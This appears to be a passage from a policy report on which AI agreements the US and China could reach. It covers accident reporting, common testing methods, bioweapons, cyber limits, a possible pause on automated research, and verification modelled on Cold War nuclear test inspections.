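Accident reports and common testing methods are feasible now. Xiao, Cai and Singer all support some version of them, they take little compute or time, and each side can keep its most sensitive techniques secret. A joint statement against AI-assisted biological weapons is also feasible, though its effect on private groups would depend on what Beijing did about open weights. Xiao thinks the easiest topics would be protecting children and helping workers whose jobs AI changes. Those talks might build goodwill but would not address dangerous frontier models.

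Limits on cyberattacks face a political obstacle, since neither government wants to give up a weapon it already uses. A limit on how fast companies may automate research faces a more basic one, because neither country has such a law at home, so Trump couldn't offer Xi one even if he wanted to. Amodei's proposal for American legislation could therefore matter to diplomacy even though it would apply only in the US.

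A mutual pause is not feasible for now because both governments reject it and neither could verify that the other was complying. Public opinion might not be the main obstacle in the US, where 64 percent of adults said in an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to josefely. The Center for American Progress expects that key groups will not take up pacing until at least one government treats it as a priority or a real possibility.

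The governments can work on verification before they agree on what to verify. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group. The institute recommends using the talks with Beijing to draft guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to check compliance. This would not commit either country to slowing down, and Bucknall and colleagues considered verification a suitable area for cooperation between rivals.

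Working in this order has a Cold War precedent. In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the US did not ratify it for years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured a nuclear explosion there. The two governments then agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.
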